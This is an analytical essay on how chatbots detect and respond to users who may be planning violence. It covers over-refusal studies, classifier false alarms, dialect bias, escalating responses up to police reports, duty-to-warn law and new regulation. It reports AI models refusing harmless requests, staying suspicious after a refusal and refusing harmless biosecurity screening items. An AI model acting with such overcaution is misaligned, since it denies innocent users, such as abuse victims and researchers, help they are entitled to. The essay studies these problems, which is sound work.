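Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, gave six models 5,914 prompts that other researchers had labelled harmless. No model refused more than 2.8% of the prompts in an older set, but refusal rates ranged from 15.2% to 45.2% on a newer set designed to be harder. These prompts were written to look dangerous, so the rates are a poor guide to everyday use, but they show that users can be refused when their honest questions look dangerous.

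With Claude Opus 5, many of the refusals came from a separate classifier rather than the chatbot. The classifier blocked 517 of the harmless prompts, or 8.7%. On one set, it blocked 17.4% of the prompts, and the chatbot refused another 6.2%. A company that trains its chatbot to refuse less may therefore see little improvement if it leaves the classifier unchanged.

Detectors that read whole conversations also flag harmless ones. TurnGate, for example, blocked about one in six harmless dialogues that shared technical terms with harmful ones.

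### Does a chatbot stay suspicious?

*Useless but Safe?* (Zheng, Morgan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether chatbots become more helpful after an innocent user explains an ambiguous remark. The researchers took 398 requests that looked harmful but had an innocent purpose, such as asking how to impersonate a celebrity online for a marketing course. Another model played the user in conversations with 14 chatbots. For each request, the researchers listed about 18 pieces of harmless information the user needed, then measured what share of them the chatbot supplied.

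| Situation | Share of needed information supplied, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| First reply to the ambiguous request | 10.5% to 37.6% |
| Reply when the user gave the innocent purpose at the start | 25.2% to 72.1% |
| Whole conversation, user never explained | 15.3% to 49.6% |
| Whole conversation, user explained | 37.0% to 75.2% |

Most of the chatbots reversed an initial refusal once the user explained. Users who complained about the refusal or merely reworded the request got a less useful next reply than average, so a frustrated innocent user may do worse than a calm one. Replies were least useful after users paused or wrote something like "I see, okay". Zheng and colleagues interpret this as suspicion, but such messages may simply give a chatbot nothing to answer.

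Explanations also had a drawback. The share of conversations containing a harmful reply rose from 7.9% at the first turn to 12.2% by the end with Claude Haiku 4.5, and from 9.4% to 65.0% with Qwen3-Next-80B. Part of the rise is probably because longer conversations give a model more chances to produce a harmful reply. All the simulated users told the truth, which real users may not do.

Jordan tested whether a refusal affects the next, unrelated request. These later requests were for a critical opinion about a type of institution and had nothing to do with violence. Five of nine models became less willing to answer after a refusal. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate of full answers fell from 26.2% to 0.3%, and GPT-5.6 Sol's fell from 59.2% to 35.3%. Claude Opus 5 and Opus 4.5 became more willing, and two other Claude models hardly changed.

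All nine models also answered less often when the conversation started with a harmless factual question, and for Gemini 3.1 Pro the drop was almost as large as after a refusal. The lower rates therefore don't necessarily show lasting suspicion, because some models may answer less often after any earlier turn.

Longer conversations do not always lead to more refusals. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) tested models on 30 harmless scenarios with 20 prompts each. Three of the models refused outright about as often as they did in a separate test that supplied context, or slightly less often. However, a chatbot's replies become part of the context for later ones, so an early misunderstanding can affect the rest of the conversation.

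### Who resembles a planner?

OpenAI acknowledges that people discuss violence because they are following the news, writing fiction, studying history, or feeling afraid or angry. Some of them will trigger a detector for planning details, and others will trigger a detector for hostile intent.

A thriller writer may want a believable target, place and time, and her villain may announce what he is going to do, so she may trigger a detector's signals for both specific details and stated intent. Suppose that 20,000 of the 10 million conversations in the worked example belong to such writers, and that the detector wrongly flags 10% of them. These writers would account for 2,000 of the 10,000 false alarms but only 0.2% of the conversations. A writer who had 20 such conversations a year could expect two flags, even though the detector's overall false positive rate was only 0.1%.

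Journalists and historians ask how past attacks happened. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) describes new limits on detailed reconstructions of mass attacks. The limits apply regardless of the user's age or reason for asking. OpenAI has in effect accepted that honest researchers will get less of this material in order to keep it from attackers.

Security staff ask when a building is busiest and which entrances people use so that they can protect it. Other defenders also need help with work that can look suspicious. *BioFirewall* (2026) included a biosecurity test in which models screened items for danger. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 37 of 100 harmless items and Claude Opus 4.8 refused 18, while Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none. The two models that refused harmless items also refused more than half of the dangerous ones, so they would have been of limited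 use to people trying to detect dangerous items.

Victims seeking protection ask about a named person's address and routine, as Ruth does. They may also be angry at that person, so a rule that requires both planning details and hostility could still flag them.

People with violent intrusive thoughts don't want them. A new father might write that he keeps imagining hurting his baby and is terrified by it. That message contains a target and an apparent wish to do harm, but his fear suggests that he doesn't plan to act. By contrast, Van Rootselaar allegedly told ChatGPT that she enjoyed her violent thoughts. A detector that ignores how people feel about their thoughts would treat the two alike.

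People venting anger are probably the largest of these groups. They may describe revenge in vivid language without any interest in carrying it out.

### Unequal errors

False alarms may also affect some communities more than others. No published study seems to have measured this for detectors of violent planning, but researchers have found unequal errors in related tools.

*Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) tested emotion classifiers on African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a dialect that many Black Americans speak. One classifier's false positive rate for anger was 25% on text with few features of the dialect and 60% on text with many. Two language models also missed joy about four times as often in AAVE as in general American English. A detector that treated anger as a warning sign could therefore wrongly flag AAVE speakers more often than other users.

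A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms for all groups of users, but some groups would still be wrongly flagged more often than others. *How AI Fails* (2025) found that a toxicity classifier flagged speakers of one dialect more often than others for saying the same thing, whatever its sensitivity setting.

The bias can also go the other way. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) tested Gemma-3-12B by asking it to complete sentences from Wikipedia. The model was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse when the user said he was Black than when he said he was white. When the request imitated AAVE without stating a race, refusals nearly disappeared. About 98% of the responses counted as refusals were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt, so the result may reflect poor service more than safety filtering. The other model in the study never refused.

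Language ability may matter too. Haq and Saldías cite earlier research in which three models, including GPT-4, withheld information more often from users who said they had limited English or little education, or that they lived outside the United States. Those models are now old, and the test used general knowledge questions.

The evidence on religion comes from *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026), which tested how 11 language models rated the urgency of reported incidents. In English, nine of them rated an abandoned bag near a subway as more urgent when the description suggested that the person who left it was Muslim. A few models rated loitering near a monument as much less urgent when the person was described that way. A company that tested only one of these scenarios could reach the wrong conclusion about its system's bias.

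Unequal error rates multiply when they occur at more than one stage. If a detector wrongly flags innocent people in one group twice as often as those in another, and reviewers wrongly accept those flags twice as often, innocent people in the first group will be reported to the police four times as often.

There is more evidence about how refusals affect people with mental illness than about how often detectors flag them. For *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 32 people who used chatbots for mental health support and 21 professionals, then interviewed 16 of them. They also cite earlier research in which such users felt abandoned or invalidated when a chatbot refused them. People who discuss suicidal or violent thoughts with a chatbot probably face more false alarms than those who don't, but nobody seems to have measured the difference.

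### Can a mild response make false alarms tolerable?

A company could reply that false alarms matter little if the consequence is mild. A flagged user might get a more general answer instead of a refusal, as in the *TRACE* scheme. Bot Mutiny describes a similar change to ChatGPT. If recent chats contain warning signs, ChatGPT will be more cautious about sharing information that people could misuse. If the 10,000 innocent users in the worked example only get vaguer answers, the company can justify using a sensitive detector.

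Tang and colleagues found some support for this argument. Their participants rated the effects of refusals from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful). The average was 3.49 for the short term and 4.07 for the long term, so they did not consider refusals very harmful overall. The professionals rated refusals slightly more favorably than the users did. But most participants were judging written scenarios, and only 13 of the 32 users had experienced such a refusal themselves.

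The argument is weaker for people who need information to stay safe. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 innocent users are in Ruth's position, and one in 100 of them is harmed because the chatbot was vague. Five people would be hurt. The detector would also give vague answers to nine real planners, but if six could easily find the information elsewhere, it would hinder only three. These numbers are invented, and different ones would make the detector look better, but the example shows that a mild response can do more harm than good.

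A second check would help only if it could recognise people like Ruth, who are among the innocent users most likely to be mistaken for planners. Letting users explain themselves would help some. But Ruth would have to tell a company that Martin beat her before getting an answer, and Paul could make the same claim about Laura.

How much Ruth loses from a vague answer also depends on the question. The chatbot could explain in full how to remove her own entry from a people-search site, since that requires no information about Martin. If it answered her fourth question in general terms, she would learn that warehouse shifts vary but still wouldn't know when she could go shopping without meeting him.

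## What should happen once the shift is detected?

If a chatbot wrongly gives Ruth a vague answer, she can try a search engine. But if the company wrongly reports her to the police, officers may question her, and Martin may learn that she has been asking about him. The company therefore needs much stronger evidence to report a user than to give a vague answer.

### From a vaguer answer to a police report

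The table lists the main responses roughly in order of severity. The third column gives a judgement about what would justify each one, not a standard that companies have adopted.

| Response | Who decides | Evidence that should be enough | What a mistake costs an innocent user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out specifics | The chatbot | Planning details and an unclear purpose | A less useful answer |
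| Refuse | The chatbot | A stated wish to harm someone, or a request with hardly any harmless use | No answer |
| Stay cautious | The chatbot | A stated wish to harm someone earlier in the conversation | Several less useful answers |
| De-escalate | The chatbot | Any sign that the user may want to hurt someone | An unneeded suggestion to seek support |
| Human review | A detector, then staff | Signs of intent together with planning details | A stranger reads private messages |
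| Ban | Staff | A clear breach of the rules, judged in context | Loss of the account, at least until an appeal |
| Tell the police | Staff | A believable risk that the user will attack someone | Questioning, and possibly criminal charges |

Leaving out specifics suits unclear cases because the chatbot doesn't have to accuse anyone. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes training GPT-5 to give a partial or high-level answer when details could be unsafe. If Paul asked about the evening shift, a chatbot could explain that hospital shifts vary without giving him a time. OpenAI also plans to withhold practical weapons information from users under 18, according to Constantin's *ChatGPT teen safety* (2026), and Rijo notes that this will apply even if a teenager has shown no violent intent.

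A vague answer can also mislead. Anthropic wants Claude to act as a "transparent conscientious objector". Claude may keep its reasons private, but it should not deliberately give a worse answer while implying that it is doing its best. This openness would help Ruth, because she would know to look elsewhere. It would also help Paul, though he would probably notice that the time was missing anyway.

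OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, says a model should refuse once a user shows illicit intent, even if it would give other people the same information. In one example, a user says he wants to build a bomb and asks for help with a school geometry problem. The model should refuse to solve the problem or even a harmless version of it. If another user asks about the same problem and mentions a bomb but no wish to build one, the model should answer. Refusing hardly hinders the first user, because anyone can look up the formula. OpenAI's reason for refusing is that helping him would implicitly endorse what he wants to do.

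Some refusals don't depend on intent. OpenAI's models should not give out private or sensitive information about people, even if it is available online. This rule would stop a chatbot from giving Laura's home address to Paul in reply to his second message, or Martin's to Ruth. It probably doesn't cover when the evening shift ends, which is a fact about a hospital, so the chatbot would still have to judge Paul's fourth message by its context.

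De-escalation comes after refusal in the table but needs less evidence, because an innocent user loses so little from it. If a user writes only that he wants to shoot someone, OpenAI prefers a reply that suggests talking to a trusted person or a professional, and it treats a bare refusal as a minor failure. A chatbot could respond this way to Paul's complaint about Laura without deciding whether he is dangerous, and the same reply would do Ruth little harm.

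Keeping a model cautious is difficult in a long conversation. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that parts of a model's safety training may degrade over a long exchange. ChatGPT may also be unable to process all of a very long conversation, in which case the system shortens it, favouring the newest and most relevant parts. If this removed a threat that Paul had made hours earlier, ChatGPT would no longer have the information that called for caution.

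OpenAI now plans to go further and end some conversations. According to Bot Mutiny, the company announced on 30 October 2026 that it was working on earlier, automated interventions for users who fixate on violence or on seriously harming another person, and Rijo reports that these chats can be ended. But the 2025 *Model Spec* tells models never to quit a conversation about mental health. A new father terrified by violent thoughts about his baby could fall under both rules, and ending his chat might leave him more alone with those thoughts.

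No person reads the messages until human review. OpenAI says its reviewers look at the flagged exchange, the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, decide that the user broke the rules, or pass the case on for a deeper investigation. If they ban the user, OpenAI also tries to close the user's other accounts and detect new ones. The user can appeal.

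A ban is a weak response to someone who may attack. It removes one source of help, but the person can use another chatbot or, like the Tumbler Ridge attacker, open a second account. A ban also makes it harder for the company to see what the person does next.

### How sure does a company need to be?

A simple formula shows why the evidence needed rises with the severity of the response. Let *B* be the harm that a response prevents if the user is dangerous, and *C* the harm it does if the user is innocent. If *p* is the probability that the user is dangerous, responding does more good than harm when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which is the same as

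*p* > *C* ÷ (*B* + *C*).

Suppose, using invented values, that withholding a shift time prevents 1,000 units of harm if the user is dangerous and causes 1 unit if the user is innocent. The company should then withhold it whenever the probability that the user is dangerous is above about 1 in 1,000. A police report might prevent 10,000 units of harm, since officers can stop a man who finds the time elsewhere, but cause 1,000 if the user is innocent. Reporting the user would therefore require a probability above 1 in 11.

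In the more careful of the two invented calculations, Paul's odds were 1 to 500 even after he said he was going to hurt Laura. At those odds, the chatbot should withhold the time, but the company should not call the police. Human review is a middle option, because a reviewer can read the conversation and revise the probability before anyone takes a more serious step.

Nobody can estimate these harms or probabilities precisely, but the formula is still useful for showing where people disagree. Two people may agree on how dangerous a user is, for example, but not on how bad a mistake would be.

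### Rules for the chatbot

OpenAI reorganised its *Model Spec* in October 2026 around five values, including minimising harm. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) says this means respecting firm safety boundaries and taking account of the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions. A new subsection covers how models should use earlier conversations, memories and other context to understand what people intend. OpenAI says its models do not yet fully behave as the document describes.

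In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new versions and found the most serious prohibitions unchanged and the overall approach similar, with several new pages on context. His main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Cases like Paul's fourth message need worked examples because both a harmless and a harmful reading are plausible.

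OpenAI and Anthropic agree that a model should refuse when a user has shown harmful intent. They differ more in how they treat unclear intent. Under OpenAI's 2025 *Model Spec*, a model should usually assume the user means well and comply unless something else rules the reply out. It should never question a user to decide whether to refuse.

Anthropic suggests that Claude imagine 1,000 people sending the same message, which leaves more to judgement. Nearly everyone who asks when a hospital's evening shift ends is a visitor, a patient, an employee or someone giving a lift, so Claude should answer. Among 1,000 people who sent all of Paul's first four messages, more would be stalkers or frightened former partners. The exercise therefore helps with a gradual plan only if Claude imagines people who sent the whole conversation.

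Anthropic also generally holds Claude to a higher standard for what it does without being asked. By that standard, the worst reply in the Florida logs may be ChatGPT's unrequested offer, minutes before the shooting, to tailor its answer if Ikner had a different weapon. But Anthropic treats direct harm as generally worse than harm that happens through someone else's free choice. It compares a locksmith who breaks into a house with one who teaches a lockpicking class to a future burglar.

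Google's guidelines for its Gemini chatbot also rule out replies that enable dangerous activities. Its policy on government requests, which covers all its services, allows it to give data to the authorities if it reasonably believes this could prevent a death or serious physical harm. Google does not seem to have published a separate standard for reporting Gemini users to the police, and Anthropic does not seem to have published one for Claude. In *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, Brinsa (2026) counts two voluntary reports by Anthropic within six weeks and finds no public threshold for either. One of the reports was about a user who allegedly threatened Anthropic's chief executive.

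### How OpenAI's police standard changed

OpenAI has published more than its competitors about when it calls the police, and its wording changed between August 2025 and April 2026.

| | August 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| When it applies | "imminent threat of serious physical harm to others" | "imminent and credible risk of harm to others" |
| What OpenAI does | It "may" refer the case | It notifies the police |
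| Target, means and timing | Not mentioned | The user need not have discussed them |
| Who judges | A small team trained on the usage policies | Trained reviewers, then a deeper investigation, with advice from mental health and behavioural experts |

The earlier statement did not list target, means and timing as requirements, but OpenAI's later emphasis on flexible criteria suggests that reviewers had given them considerable weight. No longer expecting these details brings the company closer to threat assessors, who distinguish between making a threat and posing one.

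The change from a threat of "serious physical harm" to a "risk of harm" also seems to lower the standard, though the new word "credible" may raise it again. Both versions include the word "imminent". OpenAI now adds that there may still be a "potential risk of imminent and credible violence" when the details are missing. That phrase gives reviewers a lot of freedom, because a potential risk of imminent violence could cover a user who has set no date.

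The figure of over 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026 has no baseline, so it can't show whether the new wording changed OpenAI's behaviour. Bot Mutiny points out that it also has no breakdown. OpenAI plans to start publishing a Community Safety Report in early 2027, which would be much more informative if it gave the number of cases reviewers considered and what the police found, as well as the number of referrals.

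### Should the threshold be lower?

One argument for a lower threshold is that police need time to act on a report. OpenAI's reviewers discussed Van Rootselaar's account eight months before she attacked the school. Even if they had fully believed her messages, they could have decided that an attack was not imminent. Ikner's last questions did suggest something imminent, but no reviewer could have read them and reached the police before the first shot. A strict requirement of imminence therefore tends to rule out reports early enough to be useful. In the FBI study, most shooters whose planning time was known had planned for at least a week, so earlier reports might often help.

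Greater possible harm also strengthens the case for reporting. In the invented example, a report would prevent 10,000 units of harm and was justified if the probability of harm was above 1 in 11. If the user might kill many people and a report would prevent 100,000 units, the required probability falls to about 1 in 100. Families in Tumbler Ridge could reasonably ask why a company that considered an account dangerous enough to close did not report its owner.

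OpenAI can ban people for breaking its rules on violence, but breaking them does not show that someone will attack. Closing an account is also much less serious than sending police to someone's home. A lower threshold for reporting users would give the police more names, most of them probably belonging to innocent people, and officers who receive many false alarms may take the real ones less seriously. Users who discuss violent thoughts because they are ill or frightened would be especially at risk of being reported. Even a report that leads to nothing invades the user's privacy, since a stranger has read the conversation and the police may keep a record of it.

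In August 2025, OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police because conversations with ChatGPT are uniquely private. Privacy is a weaker reason against referral when someone else is in danger, but it still counts, because many people who write about hurting others will never do so.

Deterrence may do the most harm, because it affects people whom nobody reports. If users learn that a dark remark can bring the police, some will stop making such remarks, including people whom a calm reply might have steered towards help. In the invented example, if each mistaken report did another 9,000 units of harm by frightening others away, the required probability would go back up from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 11, even with many lives at stake.

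Some evidence on whether reporting deters people from seeking help comes from psychotherapy. In a 2014 article in the *Journal of Law and Economics*, the economist Griffin Edwards compared American states before and after they required therapists to warn people whom a patient had threatened. He estimated that mandatory duties raised homicides by about 5%, perhaps because some patients avoided treatment or said less, or because therapists avoided dangerous patients. The estimate is surprisingly large, since only a small share of people who kill were probably deterred from therapy, and states that adopted such duties may have differed in other ways. It is still a reason to doubt that more reporting always makes people safer.

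The case for relaxing the "imminent" requirement seems stronger than the case for relaxing the "credible" one. Requiring credibility protects people who are joking, writing fiction or afraid of their own thoughts, while requiring imminence protects few of them and mostly delays reports about people whom reviewers already believe. A believable danger some months away doesn't always call for armed officers, and a local threat assessment team could be a better recipient if the area has one. OpenAI has also announced a feature that lets adults choose a trusted contact for it to notify, but it described the feature as support for people in distress, and a user planning an attack would have little reason to sign up.

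### The duty to warn

American law generally doesn't require people to protect strangers from someone else's crime. The best-known exception comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, a 1976 California Supreme Court decision.

In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he was going to kill a woman when she came back from Brazil. He did not name her, but the psychologist could easily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain Poddar, and they did, but they found him rational and let him go after he promised to stay away from her. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and Poddar killed her that October.

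Her parents sued the university. The court held that when a therapist determines, or by professional standards should determine, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone, the therapist must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim, which could mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking some other step. The court based this duty on the special relationship between therapist and patient. The police knew about Poddar two months before the killing, which also shows the limits of a police report.

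Later law tied the duty to an identifiable victim. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), officials had released a young offender who had threatened to kill some child in the neighbourhood, and he killed one within a day. The same court found no duty to warn, because he had not threatened any particular child. California's legislature then limited therapists' liability to cases where a patient has communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim.

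If courts extended this duty to chatbot companies, it would fit Laura's case better than the shootings that prompted the debate. Paul has named her, so a company that knew he intended to attack her would know whom to protect. Ikner's questions concerned thousands of people on a campus, and Van Rootselaar allegedly discussed places she never attacked.

Warning the victim directly would also be risky. A company might contact the wrong Laura. If it mistook Ruth for the dangerous person, it would tell Martin, who beat her, that she had been asking where he lives and when he finishes work. Reporting to the police reduces that danger but doesn't remove it, because officers might contact him too.

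Law360 reports that OpenAI argued in the Florida case that it could not have known the gunman's plans. That argument would be much weaker in the Tumbler Ridge cases, where employees had read some of the attacker's messages. OpenAI's other argument, that it had no duty to warn, depends on whether a chatbot company has a special relationship with its users. OpenAI can point out that it has hundreds of millions of users and doesn't diagnose or treat them. The victims can answer that some people use ChatGPT as a therapist, and that the company has built its own system for assessing whether users are dangerous.

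A *Tarasoff* duty is also hard to argue for in Florida. A state appeals court refused to adopt one in *Boynton v. Burglass* (1991). State law now requires psychiatrists to tell the police about a threat, but only if it is specific and the patient seems willing and able to carry it out imminently. Ikner made no threat in the published messages, so even a psychiatrist who had read them might not have had to report him.

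Canadian courts have described the danger a little more broadly. In *Smith v. Jones* (1999), the Supreme Court of Canada allowed a psychiatrist to breach lawyer-client confidentiality because of a clear, serious and imminent danger to an identifiable person or group. The potential victims were a category of people in one part of Vancouver, not named individuals. The court also took "imminent" to mean urgent and did not require a fixed date. The decision permits disclosure without creating a general duty to report, but its reading of imminence might suit chatbot companies better than a narrow one.

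### What governments have proposed or required

Canada's government introduced Bill C-34 on 10 June 2026, four months after the Tumbler Ridge shooting. The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026) explains that the bill would give AI chatbot companies a duty to act responsibly and require crisis protocols for cases involving self-harm, suicide or violence. These protocols could range from showing a helpline number to calling the police. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, who runs an AI safety group, said the bill's effect would depend on how legislators work out the details. In Ridder's *AI safety advocates say bill a good ‘first step’ on regulation* (2026), the computer scientist Kevin Leyton-Brown wanted the government to go further and address chatbots' tendency to flatter users. Addressing flattery would help in cases like the Pittsburgh stalker's, where the chatbot mainly offered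 approval.

Pressure grew in September, when reports about the attacker's chats appeared. British Columbia's attorney general asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to ensure accountability for AI (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, 2026). Prime Minister Mark Carney then said that Parliament would address AI safety in the autumn, but it was unclear whether he meant Bill C-34 or a separate law (Karadeglija, *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*, 2026).

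A European Union reporting rule may already apply. Article 18 of the Digital Services Act requires a hosting service to promptly inform the authorities if it learns of information that raises a suspicion of a crime threatening someone's life or safety. The rule includes crimes that are likely to happen but not imminent, which is a lower threshold than OpenAI's. But it covers services that store information for their users, and it is not settled how far a chatbot counts as one.

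In the United States, federal law allows but doesn't require online services to give police the contents of communications in an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury. California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires operators to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, but not for users who talk about killing someone else.

Legislators who want a duty to report could copy the federal rule on child sexual abuse material, which requires online services to report such material when they know of it but not to search for it. A similar rule for violent plans, with a low enough threshold, would have covered the account that OpenAI's staff discussed in June 2025. It would not have covered Ikner unless somebody had read his messages, and it would give companies a reason to read fewer messages. Requiring companies to search as well would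 avoid that problem, but they would then have to monitor every chatbot user's private conversations.
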